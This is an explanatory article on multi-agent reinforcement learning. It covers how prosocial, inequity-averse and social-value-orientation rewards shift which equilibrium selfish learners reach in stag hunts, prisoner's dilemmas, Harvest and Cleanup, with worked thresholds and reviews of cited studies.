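# Adding prosocially rewarded agents to groups of selfish learners to change which equilibrium they reach

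## The games, their equilibria and the change made to some agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, computer programs (agents) share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. When every agent learns only from its own reward, the group often settles into safe behaviour that earns little, even though all of them could get more by behaving differently. One remedy keeps the game's rules but changes the reward that some agents learn from, so that it also counts what others receive. These are called *prosocial-reward agents*, and agents that learn only from their own reward in the game are called *selfish learners*. How much a few prosocial-reward agents can help the rest of a group depends heavily on the game, and above all on whether a selfish learner gets more reward by cooperating once most others cooperate.

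### A stag hunt in numbers

In the stag hunt, two agents choose at the same moment between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which either can do alone. The running example has these payoffs:

| Own action | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −1 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 |

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the same payoffs as the example for joint hunting and for foraging, but varies the lone hunter's payoff, which the example fixes at −1.

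A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions from which neither agent gains by switching alone. The stag hunt has two: joint hunting, where an agent that switches to foraging drops from 2 to 1, and joint foraging, where an agent that switches to hunting drops from 1 to −1. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random and hunt two times in three, but the slightest deviation from it leads learning towards one of the other two. Joint hunting is *payoff-dominant* because it gives each agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. Joint foraging is *risk-dominant* because foraging is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage. Against such a partner, foraging earns 1 and hunting earns 0.5 on average.

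If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns an expected 2p − (1 − p) and foraging earns 1, so hunting earns more only when p is above 2/3. This value is the *hunting threshold*, p*. Foraging is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses the labels, contradicting the paper's main text.) The threshold depends partly on payoffs that nobody receives at either equilibrium. If a lone hunter receives 0.5 instead of −1, the threshold falls to 1/3 and hunting becomes risk-dominant, even though joint hunting still earns each agent 2 and joint foraging still earns each agent 1.

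The threshold also marks out the *basin of attraction* of each equilibrium, the set of starting points from which learning ends there. In the simple model that Peysakhovich and Lerer use, each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, plays the better reply to that belief, then revises it toward what the partner did. If both agents start above 2/3, they hunt, see each other hunt and become more confident that the other will hunt again. They forage and lose confidence if both start below it. When one starts above and the other below, the first loses confidence while the second gains it, and the outcome depends on which agent crosses the threshold first. If the starting beliefs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, joint hunting is certain from one-ninth of the starting points and joint foraging from four-ninths. The outcome from the remaining four-ninths depends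 on the learning rule.

Most of the agents in this literature hold no explicit beliefs. They use *independent learning*. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as each agent having its own neural network and its own stream of experience, with no sharing between agents. Each learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. An agent can be an independent learner whether its reward is selfish or prosocial, because independence describes only how it learns.

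Untrained agents act more or less at random, so each meets a partner who hunts about half the time. Hunting then has an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 1 for foraging, so both agents shift a little towards foraging. Once the partner hunts only four times in ten, the average payoff for hunting falls to 0.2, which strengthens the drift towards foraging. An agent gets no reward for the fact that its own hunting would later make hunting worthwhile for its partner. Evolutionary game theorists had found that large populations in which strategies rarely change at random also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. The drift is only a tendency, and it depends on the payoffs. With a lone-hunter payoff of 0.5, the same random start would favour hunting from the first round.

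### Fear and greed

A selfish agent may decline to cooperate out of fear that it will be the only cooperator, or out of greed, hoping to benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures both motives from the payoff table. Greed is how much more an agent gets by defecting than by cooperating when the other agent cooperates, and fear is the same difference when the other agent defects. Each motive is present if its value is positive.

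The stag hunt has fear without greed. Two successive changes to its payoffs produce the other standard games. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 1 to 3 gives a prisoner's dilemma, which has both fear and greed. Then swapping the payoffs for cooperating alone and for joint defection makes joint defection the worst outcome and gives hawk-dove, also known as chicken, which has only greed.

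| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both defect |
| Hawk-dove | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | One cooperates, the other defects |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) sorts the three games by the same two motives and extends the idea to games with many steps, which it calls sequential social dilemmas.

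As the last column shows, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium among selfish agents only in the stag hunt. If an intervention gets both agents to hunt stag and is then withdrawn, they keep hunting stag because neither gains by stopping. In the prisoner's dilemma, both return to defecting. Making one agent a reliable cooperator doesn't help there either, since a selfish partner earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The same is true in hawk-dove, where the selfish partner of a reliable cooperator ends up playing hawk.

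The claim that altered agents "change which equilibrium the group reaches" is therefore accurate for the stag hunt, where both outcomes were already equilibria for selfish agents and the altered agents only affect which one the group learns to play. The claim is true in a weaker sense for hawk-dove, where the intervention can determine who gives way. It is wrong for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, so more cooperation requires a lasting change in somebody's incentives.

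When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated and agents can respond to earlier play, mutual cooperation can also become an equilibrium, through strategies that answer defection with defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such strategies out of their analysis because a stag hunt doesn't need them, as its best outcome is already an equilibrium of a single round. The larger environments below last a thousand steps and let agents react to one another, so nobody has a full list of their equilibria. For those environments, it is safer to describe the outcome that learning reaches than to call it an equilibrium.

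### Harvest and Cleanup

Most of the evidence outside the stag hunt comes from two games, both played on a grid by five agents who see only the area around them. Their standard form comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). An episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, and later studies of both games mostly keep that length. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Each action is a small movement, a turn or a shot of a beam, so an agent can cooperate only by stringing many actions together.

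**Harvest** is a commons dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to take too much from a shared stock and cooperation means holding back. Apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot produces a new apple with probability 0.05 if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. A patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends.

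*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) introduces *HarvestPatch*, a variant that places the apples in separate patches, each too far from the others to help them regrow. This turns the dilemma into one clear decision, whether to eat the last apple in a patch. Eating it gives an immediate reward of 1 but kills the patch, whereas leaving it brings a benefit only later, and only if everyone else leaves it too.

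**Cleanup** is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. In the textbook form, each of n players holds some tokens and may put any number of them into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by M, which is between 1 and n, and split equally among all the players. With the usual values of four players and M = 1.6, a token in the pot returns 1.6 tokens to the group, including 0.4 to the player who contributed it. In Cleanup, agents contribute time instead of tokens. Apples grow in an orchard, and a river some distance away fills with waste, which slows their growth and, beyond a certain level, stops it. (One formula in the 2018 paper's appendix has apples growing faster with more waste, which contradicts its main text.) Training episodes begin with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent can clean the river, but it has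 to leave the orchard to do so and eats nothing while it is away.

In both games every agent also has a *fining beam*. A hit reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss changes neither. One fine cancels the reward from fifty apples.

Selfish learners do badly in these settings. Harvest grew out of a commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which trained twelve independent learners together. The apples lasted for roughly the first 900 episodes, mainly because the agents were still inefficient at collecting them. As the agents improved, the stock collapsed, and at the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the problem was the presence of other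 agents rather than the difficulty of the task. The group eventually recovered because the agents learned to shoot one another with a beam, which in this older game removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. This left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

In McKee and colleagues' selfish populations, agents instead learned not to use the beam. Returns were negative at first because agents fined one another at random, and the agents still failed to cooperate after they stopped. Collective return ended near 588 in HarvestPatch, where the best populations in the study passed 1,500, and at about −10 in Cleanup.

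### Reading a game from its Schelling diagram

A game with five players and a thousand steps has no payoff table to inspect. The usual substitute is the *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It treats every agent as either a cooperator or a defector and plots what one more agent would earn in each role against x, the number of other agents who cooperate. The line C(x) is the payoff to a cooperator, and the line D(x) is the payoff to a defector.

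Hughes, Leibo and colleagues use the lines to define a sequential social dilemma among N agents. Universal cooperation must give each agent a higher payoff than either universal defection or cooperating alone. Defecting must also yield more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. Their printed inequalities index the two payoffs by the total number of cooperators, but that total changes when an agent switches between cooperating and defecting. Comparing C(x) with D(x) at the same x avoids this problem.

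Selfish learning pushes the number of cooperators down where the defector's line is higher and up where the cooperator's line is higher. In the running stag hunt, the diagram has only two positions: C = −1 and D = 1 with no other hunter, and C = 2 and D = 1 with one. The lines cross between them, and beyond the crossing cooperation sustains itself. In a many-player game with this shape, the crossing is a tipping point. In a prisoner's dilemma, the defector's line is higher throughout. In hawk-dove, the lines cross the other way, so groups tend towards a mixture in which some cooperate and others exploit them.

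To draw the lines of the diagram for a game like Harvest, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate and agents that reliably defect, but no one can specify such behaviour in advance. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues instead trained these agents in modified environments. In Harvest, they made some agents show restraint by preventing them from gathering apples where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward so that they would clean. They then recorded the rewards of cooperators and defectors in groups with every mix of the two. The Cleanup diagram showed that agents had a motive to defect from greed but not from fear.

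Others have since built the same diagram in different ways. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used *SocialJax*, a suite of fast re-implementations of these games. They took cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards, and averaged over 30 episodes. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup, counted anyone who spent at least 76 steps of an episode cleaning as a cooperator, and compared how many apples cooperators and defectors ate. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used *OpenSocialJax*, a version of both games with hidden rules that players must discover. They told some copies of one language model (GPT-6-Luna) to put the group's total above their own score, and others to care only about their own score.

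All four constructions find greed in Cleanup, which looks like a many-player hawk-dove. Among human players, a lone defector among cooperators ate about 466 apples, while each player ate 372 when everyone cooperated. Fear was absent, because a lone cooperator ate 150 apples, more than the 110 each player got when all defected. Some cleaning is better than none, even for the person who does it. The language-model agents showed the same pattern. In SocialJax, apples grow only when there are at least three cleaners, so a lone cleaner achieves little, but greed again appears once enough others clean. The human diagram is the weakest of the four as evidence of cause and effect, because the players chose their own roles and the researchers sorted them afterwards. This is less of a worry because the diagram agrees with those built from assigned roles.

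It is less clear what kind of game Harvest is. In SocialJax it has the payoff structure of a stag hunt. Agents do better to defect if some of the others defect, and better to cooperate if all the others cooperate. Cooperation is fragile, however, because on the open map a single defector eats the last apple in a patch and severely reduces everyone's returns. In OpenSocialJax, defecting brings higher returns whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this disagreement. OpenSocialJax adds colours and ripening stages to the apples and hides which ones give the most reward. Its cooperators follow a written instruction, whereas those in SocialJax learned their restraint. It also has only three runs for each group composition.

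The disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes to tip a group in Harvest from one equilibrium to another, because only the first diagram contains a second equilibrium. The diagrams can differ because Hughes, Leibo and colleagues define a Schelling diagram for a game together with a chosen set of cooperative policies and a chosen set of defecting ones, and a different choice of policies can give a different diagram. A tipping point read off such a diagram holds for agents that behave like those used to draw it.

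### Prosocial-reward agents, committed cooperators and punishers

McKee and colleagues borrow a distinction from social psychology between the *given* payoffs, which the rules of a game produce, and the *effective* payoffs, on which a player acts. The two are the same for a selfish learner but differ for a prosocial-reward agent. Apples and stags keep their given payoffs, but the reward that trains the agent also depends on what others receive. The agent still learns how to behave, and it may learn to stop cooperating. In the running stag hunt example, an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally is more willing to hunt than a selfish one, but it still forages if it expects its partner to hunt less than one time in three.

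A *committed cooperator*, which evolutionary game theorists call a zealot, has no such threshold. It always cooperates, even when this lowers its own payoff. A *punisher* reduces the payoff other agents get from defecting, and may or may not cooperate itself.

Because of these differences, two prosocial-reward agents may not have the same effect as two committed cooperators. In a group of five, two committed cooperators always cooperate, so the three selfish learners never face fewer than two cooperators, and the Schelling diagram shows their incentives directly. Prosocial-reward agents, however, may forage or over-harvest like everyone else early in training, and in Cleanup one may leave the other to clean the river. A number calculated for committed cooperators therefore applies to prosocial-reward agents only if their altered reward keeps them cooperating throughout. Otherwise, the group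 is likely to need more of them.

A punisher that only fines and never cleans does not add to the number of cooperators. It lowers the defector's line for every agent within reach, and it loses little reward by doing so. Fining four defectors once each takes 4 points from the punisher and 200 from the defectors in total. A single punisher may therefore do what several cooperators could not, though each fine destroys 51 points of the group's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues argue that fining suits Harvest better than Cleanup, because a fine can discourage over-harvesting at the moment it happens, whereas fining an idle agent does not make cleaning any more attractive.

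The categories can also overlap, which has caused some confusion. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues altered agents' rewards to penalise them for earning less than others (envy) or more than others (guilt), and called both inequity aversion. But the envious agents affected the group by fining defectors, while the guilty ones did so by cleaning or holding back. The numbers needed also differed widely. One envious agent in five made a difference in Harvest, whereas guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it. Quoting either figure as the number of "prosocial agents" that a group needs would be misleading.

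The *prosocial share*, f, is the fraction of the whole population that are prosocial-reward agents. Group size matters because it determines how large a share one altered agent makes up. One agent is half of a pair (f = 0.5) and a fifth of a Harvest group (f = 0.2), so a finding that a single agent was enough in a two-player stag hunt applies to a large prosocial share.

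## Choosing the altered reward and its strength

Researchers have mostly used three kinds of altered reward: a weighted average of the agent's own reward and others' rewards, a penalty for unequal rewards, and a penalty for missing a target division of reward. In the stag hunt used as the running example, these move the hunting threshold by very different amounts, and one common version moves it the wrong way.

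### Prosocial weight

The simplest altered reward for a two-player game is

(1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward,

where s is the *prosocial weight*. A selfish learner has s = 0, an agent with s = 0.5 counts both players equally, and an agent with s = 1 ignores its own reward.

Joint hunting is still worth 2 to such an agent and joint foraging is still worth 1, because both players receive the same amount. Only the mismatched outcomes change. With s = 0.5, which weights both players' rewards equally, hunting alone is worth 0 instead of −1 (half of −1 plus half of the partner's 1), and foraging while the partner hunts is worth 0 instead of 1. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is now worth 2p and foraging 1 − p, so hunting is the better reply when p is above 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a selfish agent.

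For other payoffs, let h be the payoff of joint hunting, g of hunting alone, c of foraging against a hunter and m of joint foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer call a game a *generalised stag hunt* if h > c ≥ m > g, and they derive the threshold

p* = [(m − g) − s(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

In the running example this is (2 − 2s)/3.

The first of the two parts of their main theorem is that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent's prosocial weight rises. With two selfish learners, joint hunting is certain from one-ninth of the starting points and joint foraging from four-ninths. Giving one agent equal weights makes each outcome certain from two-ninths. If both agents have equal weights, joint hunting is certain from four-ninths and joint foraging from one-ninth, the reverse of the selfish case.

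The second part is that, for some weight no greater than 1, learning can end only in joint hunting, even if only one agent has that weight. That agent hunts no matter what it believes about its partner. The partner sees it hunt round after round, becomes more confident that it will keep hunting, and eventually hunts too.

To find that weight, take an agent that is sure its partner will forage. Hunting anyway costs the agent m − g and gives its partner an extra c − m. The agent is willing to hunt if s(c − m) is at least (1 − s)(m − g), which rearranges to

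s ≥ (m − g)/(c − g).

In the running example, c and m are both 1, so a forager gains nothing from having a hunter for a partner. An agent with a weight s below 1 would therefore rather forage than hunt alone, and at s = 1 it is indifferent. This means that an equal-weight agent is not a committed cooperator here.

The required weight is very different in a stag hunt where joint hunting still gives each player 2 and joint foraging 1, but a lone hunter receives 0.5 and its foraging partner 1.75. A selfish learner's threshold is still 2/3, but a weight of only 0.4 now makes hunting a best reply whatever the partner does. A designer therefore can't use the selfish threshold to work out how strong the altered reward has to be, because that depends on how much a lone hunter benefits its partner.

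Setting s close to 1 produces something near a committed hunter, but such an agent also accepts very bad trades. With s = 0.9, it will give up 5 points to give its partner 1, because it counts the loss as 0.5 and the gain as 0.9. With s at or below 0.5, an agent knowingly lowers its own payoff only if its partner gains at least as much as the agent loses. Peysakhovich and Lerer used only weights of 0 and 0.5 in their experiments for this reason.

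The theorem covers two-player stag hunts under the simple belief-based learning described earlier. It extends to symmetric games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt. It does not cover games with greed, where a selfish partner may exploit the agent with the prosocial reward.

### Inequity aversion

A second family of rewards comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in laboratory games share and punish in some settings and behave selfishly in others. For two players, their formula is

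own reward − α × (how far the partner is ahead) − β × (how far the agent is ahead).

Here α is the *envy weight* and β the *guilt weight*, and only one of the two penalties can apply at a time.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β), and that β is at least 0 but below 1. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, a person who is ahead would throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

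The formula gives the agent a prosocial weight that depends on whether it is ahead of or behind its partner. When the agent is ahead, its reward equals (1 − β) × own reward + β × partner's reward, so guilt acts as a positive prosocial weight. When it is behind, its reward equals (1 + α) × own reward − α × partner's reward, so envy acts as a negative prosocial weight, and the agent gains from its partner's losses.

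In the running stag hunt the two players are level when they do the same thing and 2 points apart when they don't. Each altered reward therefore changes only the mismatched outcomes:

| Agent's reward | Hunt together | Hunt alone | Forage while partner hunts | Forage together | Hunting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Prosocial weight, s = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
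| Guilt only, β = 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Envy only, α = 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Guilt makes it less attractive to forage while the partner hunts but doesn't reduce the loss from hunting alone, so it lowers the threshold less than an equal prosocial weight does. Envy raises the threshold because it also penalizes the lone hunter for earning less than its partner, which makes the loss from hunting alone worse.

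With an envy weight α and a guilt weight β, the threshold is (2 + 2α)/(3 + 2α + 2β). An agent whose envy weight is more than twice its guilt weight is less willing to hunt than a selfish learner. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, the threshold always stays above 4/7, so foraging remains the better reply to a partner who hunts half the time. An agent with guilt alone violates their assumption that β ≤ α, but that assumption describes people, and designers of artificial agents need not follow it.

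Envy can still be useful where agents can punish. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues got their strongest results in Harvest and Cleanup with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In a pair, an agent with that envy weight will give up 1 point to take 1.2 points from a partner who is ahead, and the fining beam takes 50. The running stag hunt has no punishment, and the same envy weight would raise the threshold there to 12/13.

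In a group of n players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and divides the total penalty by n − 1, so that the penalty does not grow with group size. The agent ignores inequality among the others.

The formula needs one more change before it can work in games with many steps. Suppose two agents each eat an apple every ten steps, but never on the same step. They earn the same over the episode, yet a step-by-step comparison would show one of them ahead at every apple. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time, an approach known as *temporal smoothing*. At each step,

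smoothed reward = γλ × previous smoothed reward + reward at this step,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less the learner values later rewards than immediate ones, and λ is a setting that makes the total fade faster. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would add 1 to the total on the step when the agent ate it, 0.9 on the next step and 0.81 on the one after. The inequity penalties then use the smoothed rewards in place of the payoffs.

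The penalty applies at every step, so a single apple keeps adding to it. With γλ = 0.9, an apple's contributions add up to ten times its value. For an agent that stays ahead throughout, a guilt weight of 0.05 would act roughly like a weight of 0.5 in a one-shot game. Weights from one-shot and multi-step games are therefore not directly comparable.

Smoothing also lets the penalty arrive early. Learners find it hard to connect over-harvesting with the damage it does much later. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues argue that guilt penalises the over-harvester as soon as it pulls ahead. Envy penalises the others at the same time, which gives them a reason to fine the over-harvester while it is still over-harvesting.

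### Social value orientation

McKee and colleagues instead give each agent a target for how reward should be divided. They first turn the observed division into a *reward angle*:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward).

If the others receive nothing, the angle is 0°. If they receive as much as the agent on average, it is 45°, and it approaches 90° as the agent's share shrinks towards nothing. The agent's *social value orientation* (SVO) is its target angle, and its training reward is

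own reward − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The angle uses smoothed rewards, as in the inequity-aversion reward. McKee and colleagues chose w = 0.2 for HarvestPatch and w = 0.1 for Cleanup because populations of agents with a 90° target earned the most with those values.

The agent's own reward stays in the formula at full strength, whatever the target angle. An SVO agent with a 90° target, which McKee and colleagues call altruistic, therefore differs from an agent with a prosocial weight of 1.

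In the running stag hunt, the players receive equal rewards whether they hunt together or forage together. The angle depends only on the proportions between rewards, so it is 45° whenever everyone is rewarded equally. An agent with a 45° target therefore incurs no penalty in either equilibrium, and it prefers the better one only because its own reward is higher there. A different target wouldn't help, because both outcomes would be equally far from it.

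The target does have an indirect effect, because it penalises mismatched outcomes. A lone hunter receives −1 and its partner 1, so the ratio is −1 and the angle is −45°, which is 90° from the target. The lone forager has the same ratio and penalty. If k is the size of that penalty, the hunting threshold becomes (2 + k)/(3 + 2k), the same as for an inequity-averse agent with equal envy and guilt. The threshold falls towards 1/2 as the penalty grows but never reaches it. With w = 0.2 and angles measured in radians, it is about 0.64, only slightly below the selfish 0.67.

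The example also shows a flaw in the angle as a measure. The lone hunter and the lone forager both have an angle of −45°, but only the hunter has made a sacrifice. An agent with a 90° target would receive the same large penalty in either role, even though such a target should encourage the hunter's sacrifice. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, point out that this ambiguity arises whenever one side's reward is negative. In Harvest and Cleanup, negative rewards come only from fining, which is common early in training.

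An agent can also move towards a high target angle without helping anyone, by lowering its own reward. If everyone has 4 points, the angle is 45°. It rises to about 63° if the others' mean doubles to 8, but also if the agent halves its own reward to 2. Only the term for the agent's own reward in the formula makes raising the others' mean preferable.

### How much weight a game requires

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to calculate how strong the concern for others has to be. Before the game, every player agrees to keep a share s of its own reward and to divide the rest equally among the other players. The *self-interest level* is the largest share they can all keep while cooperation is still each player's best reply to anything the others do. A higher s means a lower prosocial weight. In a two-player game, a self-interest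 level of 3/4 corresponds to a prosocial weight of 1/4.

That figure is for their prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. A player that keeps a share q of its reward gives up q by cooperating and gets back 3(1 − q) from its partner. These amounts are equal at q = 3/4. The figure is 2/3 for their versions of chicken and the stag hunt.

Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which cooperating always raises the group's total, whatever the others do. The stag hunt used as the running example doesn't qualify, because a lone hunter reduces the pair's total from 2 to 0. The stag hunt in which a lone hunter receives 0.5 and its partner 1.75 does qualify, because the total rises from 2 to 2.25. Its self-interest level is 0.6. In any generalised stag hunt, a prosocial weight below one half can make hunting a best reply whatever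 the other player does only if a lone hunter raises the pair's total.

An older, less demanding measure, from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011), is the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's payoff to make the outcome with the highest total a Nash equilibrium. This fraction is zero for any stag hunt because joint hunting is already an equilibrium, so the measure can't show whether learners will reach it.

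The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table shows the difference between the two tests. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If both agents have a prosocial weight of at least 1/4, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but cooperating is a best reply to a defector only when the weight reaches 1/2. Between these values, the altered rewards turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At a weight of 0.3, for example, an agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to do so at least 80% of the time. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and two agents that start by acting at random would probably drift into it.

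In the four-player public goods game described earlier, contributing a token lowers the player's own reward by 0.6 and raises each of the others' by 0.4. An agent that puts weight s on the others' average reward and 1 − s on its own contributes if 0.4s ≥ 0.6(1 − s), or s ≥ 0.6. In general, the weight must be at least 1 − M/n, where M is the multiplier and n is the number of players. In some games, no fraction of the total reward is enough. Apt and Schäfer's measure is infinite for the tragedy of the commons, in which each player chooses how much of a shared resource to use, because a player near the group's best outcome clearly gains from using slightly more while the group loses almost nothing.

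Spreading concern evenly over the group may also be wasteful. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player prisoner's dilemmas in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and creates a benefit of 3. In the first game the other two players split the benefit, and in the second it all goes to the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, each player in either game can keep at most 3/5 of its reward without gaining by defecting. If players may choose whom to share with, the limit in the circle rises to 3/4, because each player needs to share only in the reward of the one player it can help. The limit in the first game stays at 3/5. This suggests basing an agent's altered reward on the rewards of the players its actions affect.

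Games like Harvest have no payoff table from which to calculate the self-interest level, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until the group was complete. They then continued training while lowering, in steps, the share of its own reward that each agent kept. Starting from selfish agents made the test harder, so if these agents ended up cooperating, the starting point was probably not the reason. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any share.

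They used seven-player versions of both standard games, with five training runs for each. In Commons Harvest, the mean total was 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their reward and 540 when they kept 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between the two. In Clean Up, they estimated a level between 0.25 and 0.29. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent's own apple counts 2.5 times as much as one eaten by any other agent in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. These lower ends correspond to prosocial weights of about 0.71 and 0.75 on the others' average reward, well above the equal weighting that Peysakhovich and Lerer treat as a sensible maximum.

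These figures are rough, and the difference between the two games depends on the significance cut-off. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.1 and ruled out a share of 0.29 in Clean Up with a p-value of 0.06. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate. The standard for full cooperation was also only the best total the agents reached in training. In Commons Harvest, seven agents working for the group's total still collected less than one agent did alone. A slightly larger kept share also led to cooperation, though more slowly, when training started from agents that had never met others instead of from selfish groups. A weaker altered reward may therefore be enough for a group that has not yet settled into selfish behaviour.

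Both papers alter every player's reward. For a game with a payoff table, a designer can still use the self-interest level to work out how strongly to alter one agent's reward so that it cooperates whatever the others do, because its incentives depend only on the weights in its own reward. But the level doesn't give the number of agents to alter when the rest stay selfish. Apt and Schäfer mention one study that counted agents, in which Hoefer and Skopalik (2009) calculated the smallest number of pure altruists needed to make the best outcome an equilibrium in congestion games. In these games, players choose among facilities that get worse as more players use them.

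Exchanging rewards also benefits the agents that do the work. After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one of the agents in the 2025 study became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. A prosocial-reward agent in the same position would have a high training reward but no apples and no share of the others' rewards, because altering its reward transfers nothing from them.

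### Noise, missing information and unequal roles

An agent's altered reward varies with what other agents do, most of which is unrelated to its own actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this noise can slow learning when the agent has little influence on the others' payoffs. The amount of noise depends on whether the altered reward uses the sum or the average of the others' rewards. Suppose every agent's reward in a group of n varies equally and independently, and one agent gives its own reward the same weight as the sum or average. With the sum, the noise relative to the agent's own reward is √n times what a selfish learner faces, which is more than double in a group of five and ten times in a group of a hundred. With the average, it is about 12% higher in a group of five and barely higher in a group of a hundred.

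Averaging makes help aimed at individuals almost disappear from the reward in a large group. With a hundred agents, giving 1 point to one other agent counts for only 1/99 of a point. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 and four players, an agent contributes at a weight of 0.6 on the others' average or 1/3 on their sum. With forty players, the weight has to be 0.96 on the average but only about 0.38 on the sum. Summing keeps the required weight moderate, but in a large group the agent's own reward then has almost no influence on its choices. Peysakhovich and Lerer noted this problem with summing and used the average in their five-player experiments.

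Even without noise, a very strong concern for the group can make learning worse. When all agents in the 2025 experiments trained on the group's total, they did no better than when trained at the self-interest level, and one Clean Up run became unstable when the kept share was very low. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when much of its reward still reflects its own actions. A shared reward can also produce "lazy" agents, which learn to do little because they receive the reward anyway.

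All of these rewards require the designer to know what the other agents receive. This is easy in a simulation, where Hughes, Leibo and colleagues even let every agent see every other agent's smoothed reward at each step. Outside a simulation, the others' rewards may be unknown. Demir and colleagues replaced the shared information with local estimates. Each agent stores the smoothed rewards of the agents it can see and copies its neighbours' most recent estimates for the rest.

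Demir and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned with groups whose members have unequal roles. Inequity aversion and a 45° SVO target both treat a difference in reward as a sign that someone has behaved badly. This is a mistake if some agents earn less even when everyone cooperates. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction and so gets five extra years whatever happens. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three. A fairness reward then assigns guilt to the cooperator and envy to the defector.

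Their first correction scores each agent against its own range of outcomes. They subtract the agent's lowest smoothed reward so far from its current one and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest, which gives a score from 0 to 1. In the prisoners' example, rescaling by each player's range of sentences gives the cooperator 0 and the defector 1. Rescaling also fixes a problem with the SVO angle. In the running stag hunt example, rescaling payoffs from their range of −1 to 2 makes the lone hunter's angle 90° and the lone forager's 0°, so the reward can distinguish between them. Joint hunting and joint foraging both remain at 45°, so the target still does not favour the better equilibrium.

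The second correction multiplies the fairness penalty by a separate factor for each agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment can have a stronger concern for others.

Demir and colleagues tested the corrected rewards in a ten-player version of Harvest in which five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Agents could temporarily zap one another out of the game, as in the older commons game. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving. With ordinary SVO, the low earners zapped the high earners in particular, because that narrowed the gap. With the corrected versions, both types were out of the game equally often, and returns rose. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, corrected inequity aversion led both agents to collect only their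 own coins, even though their coins had different values.

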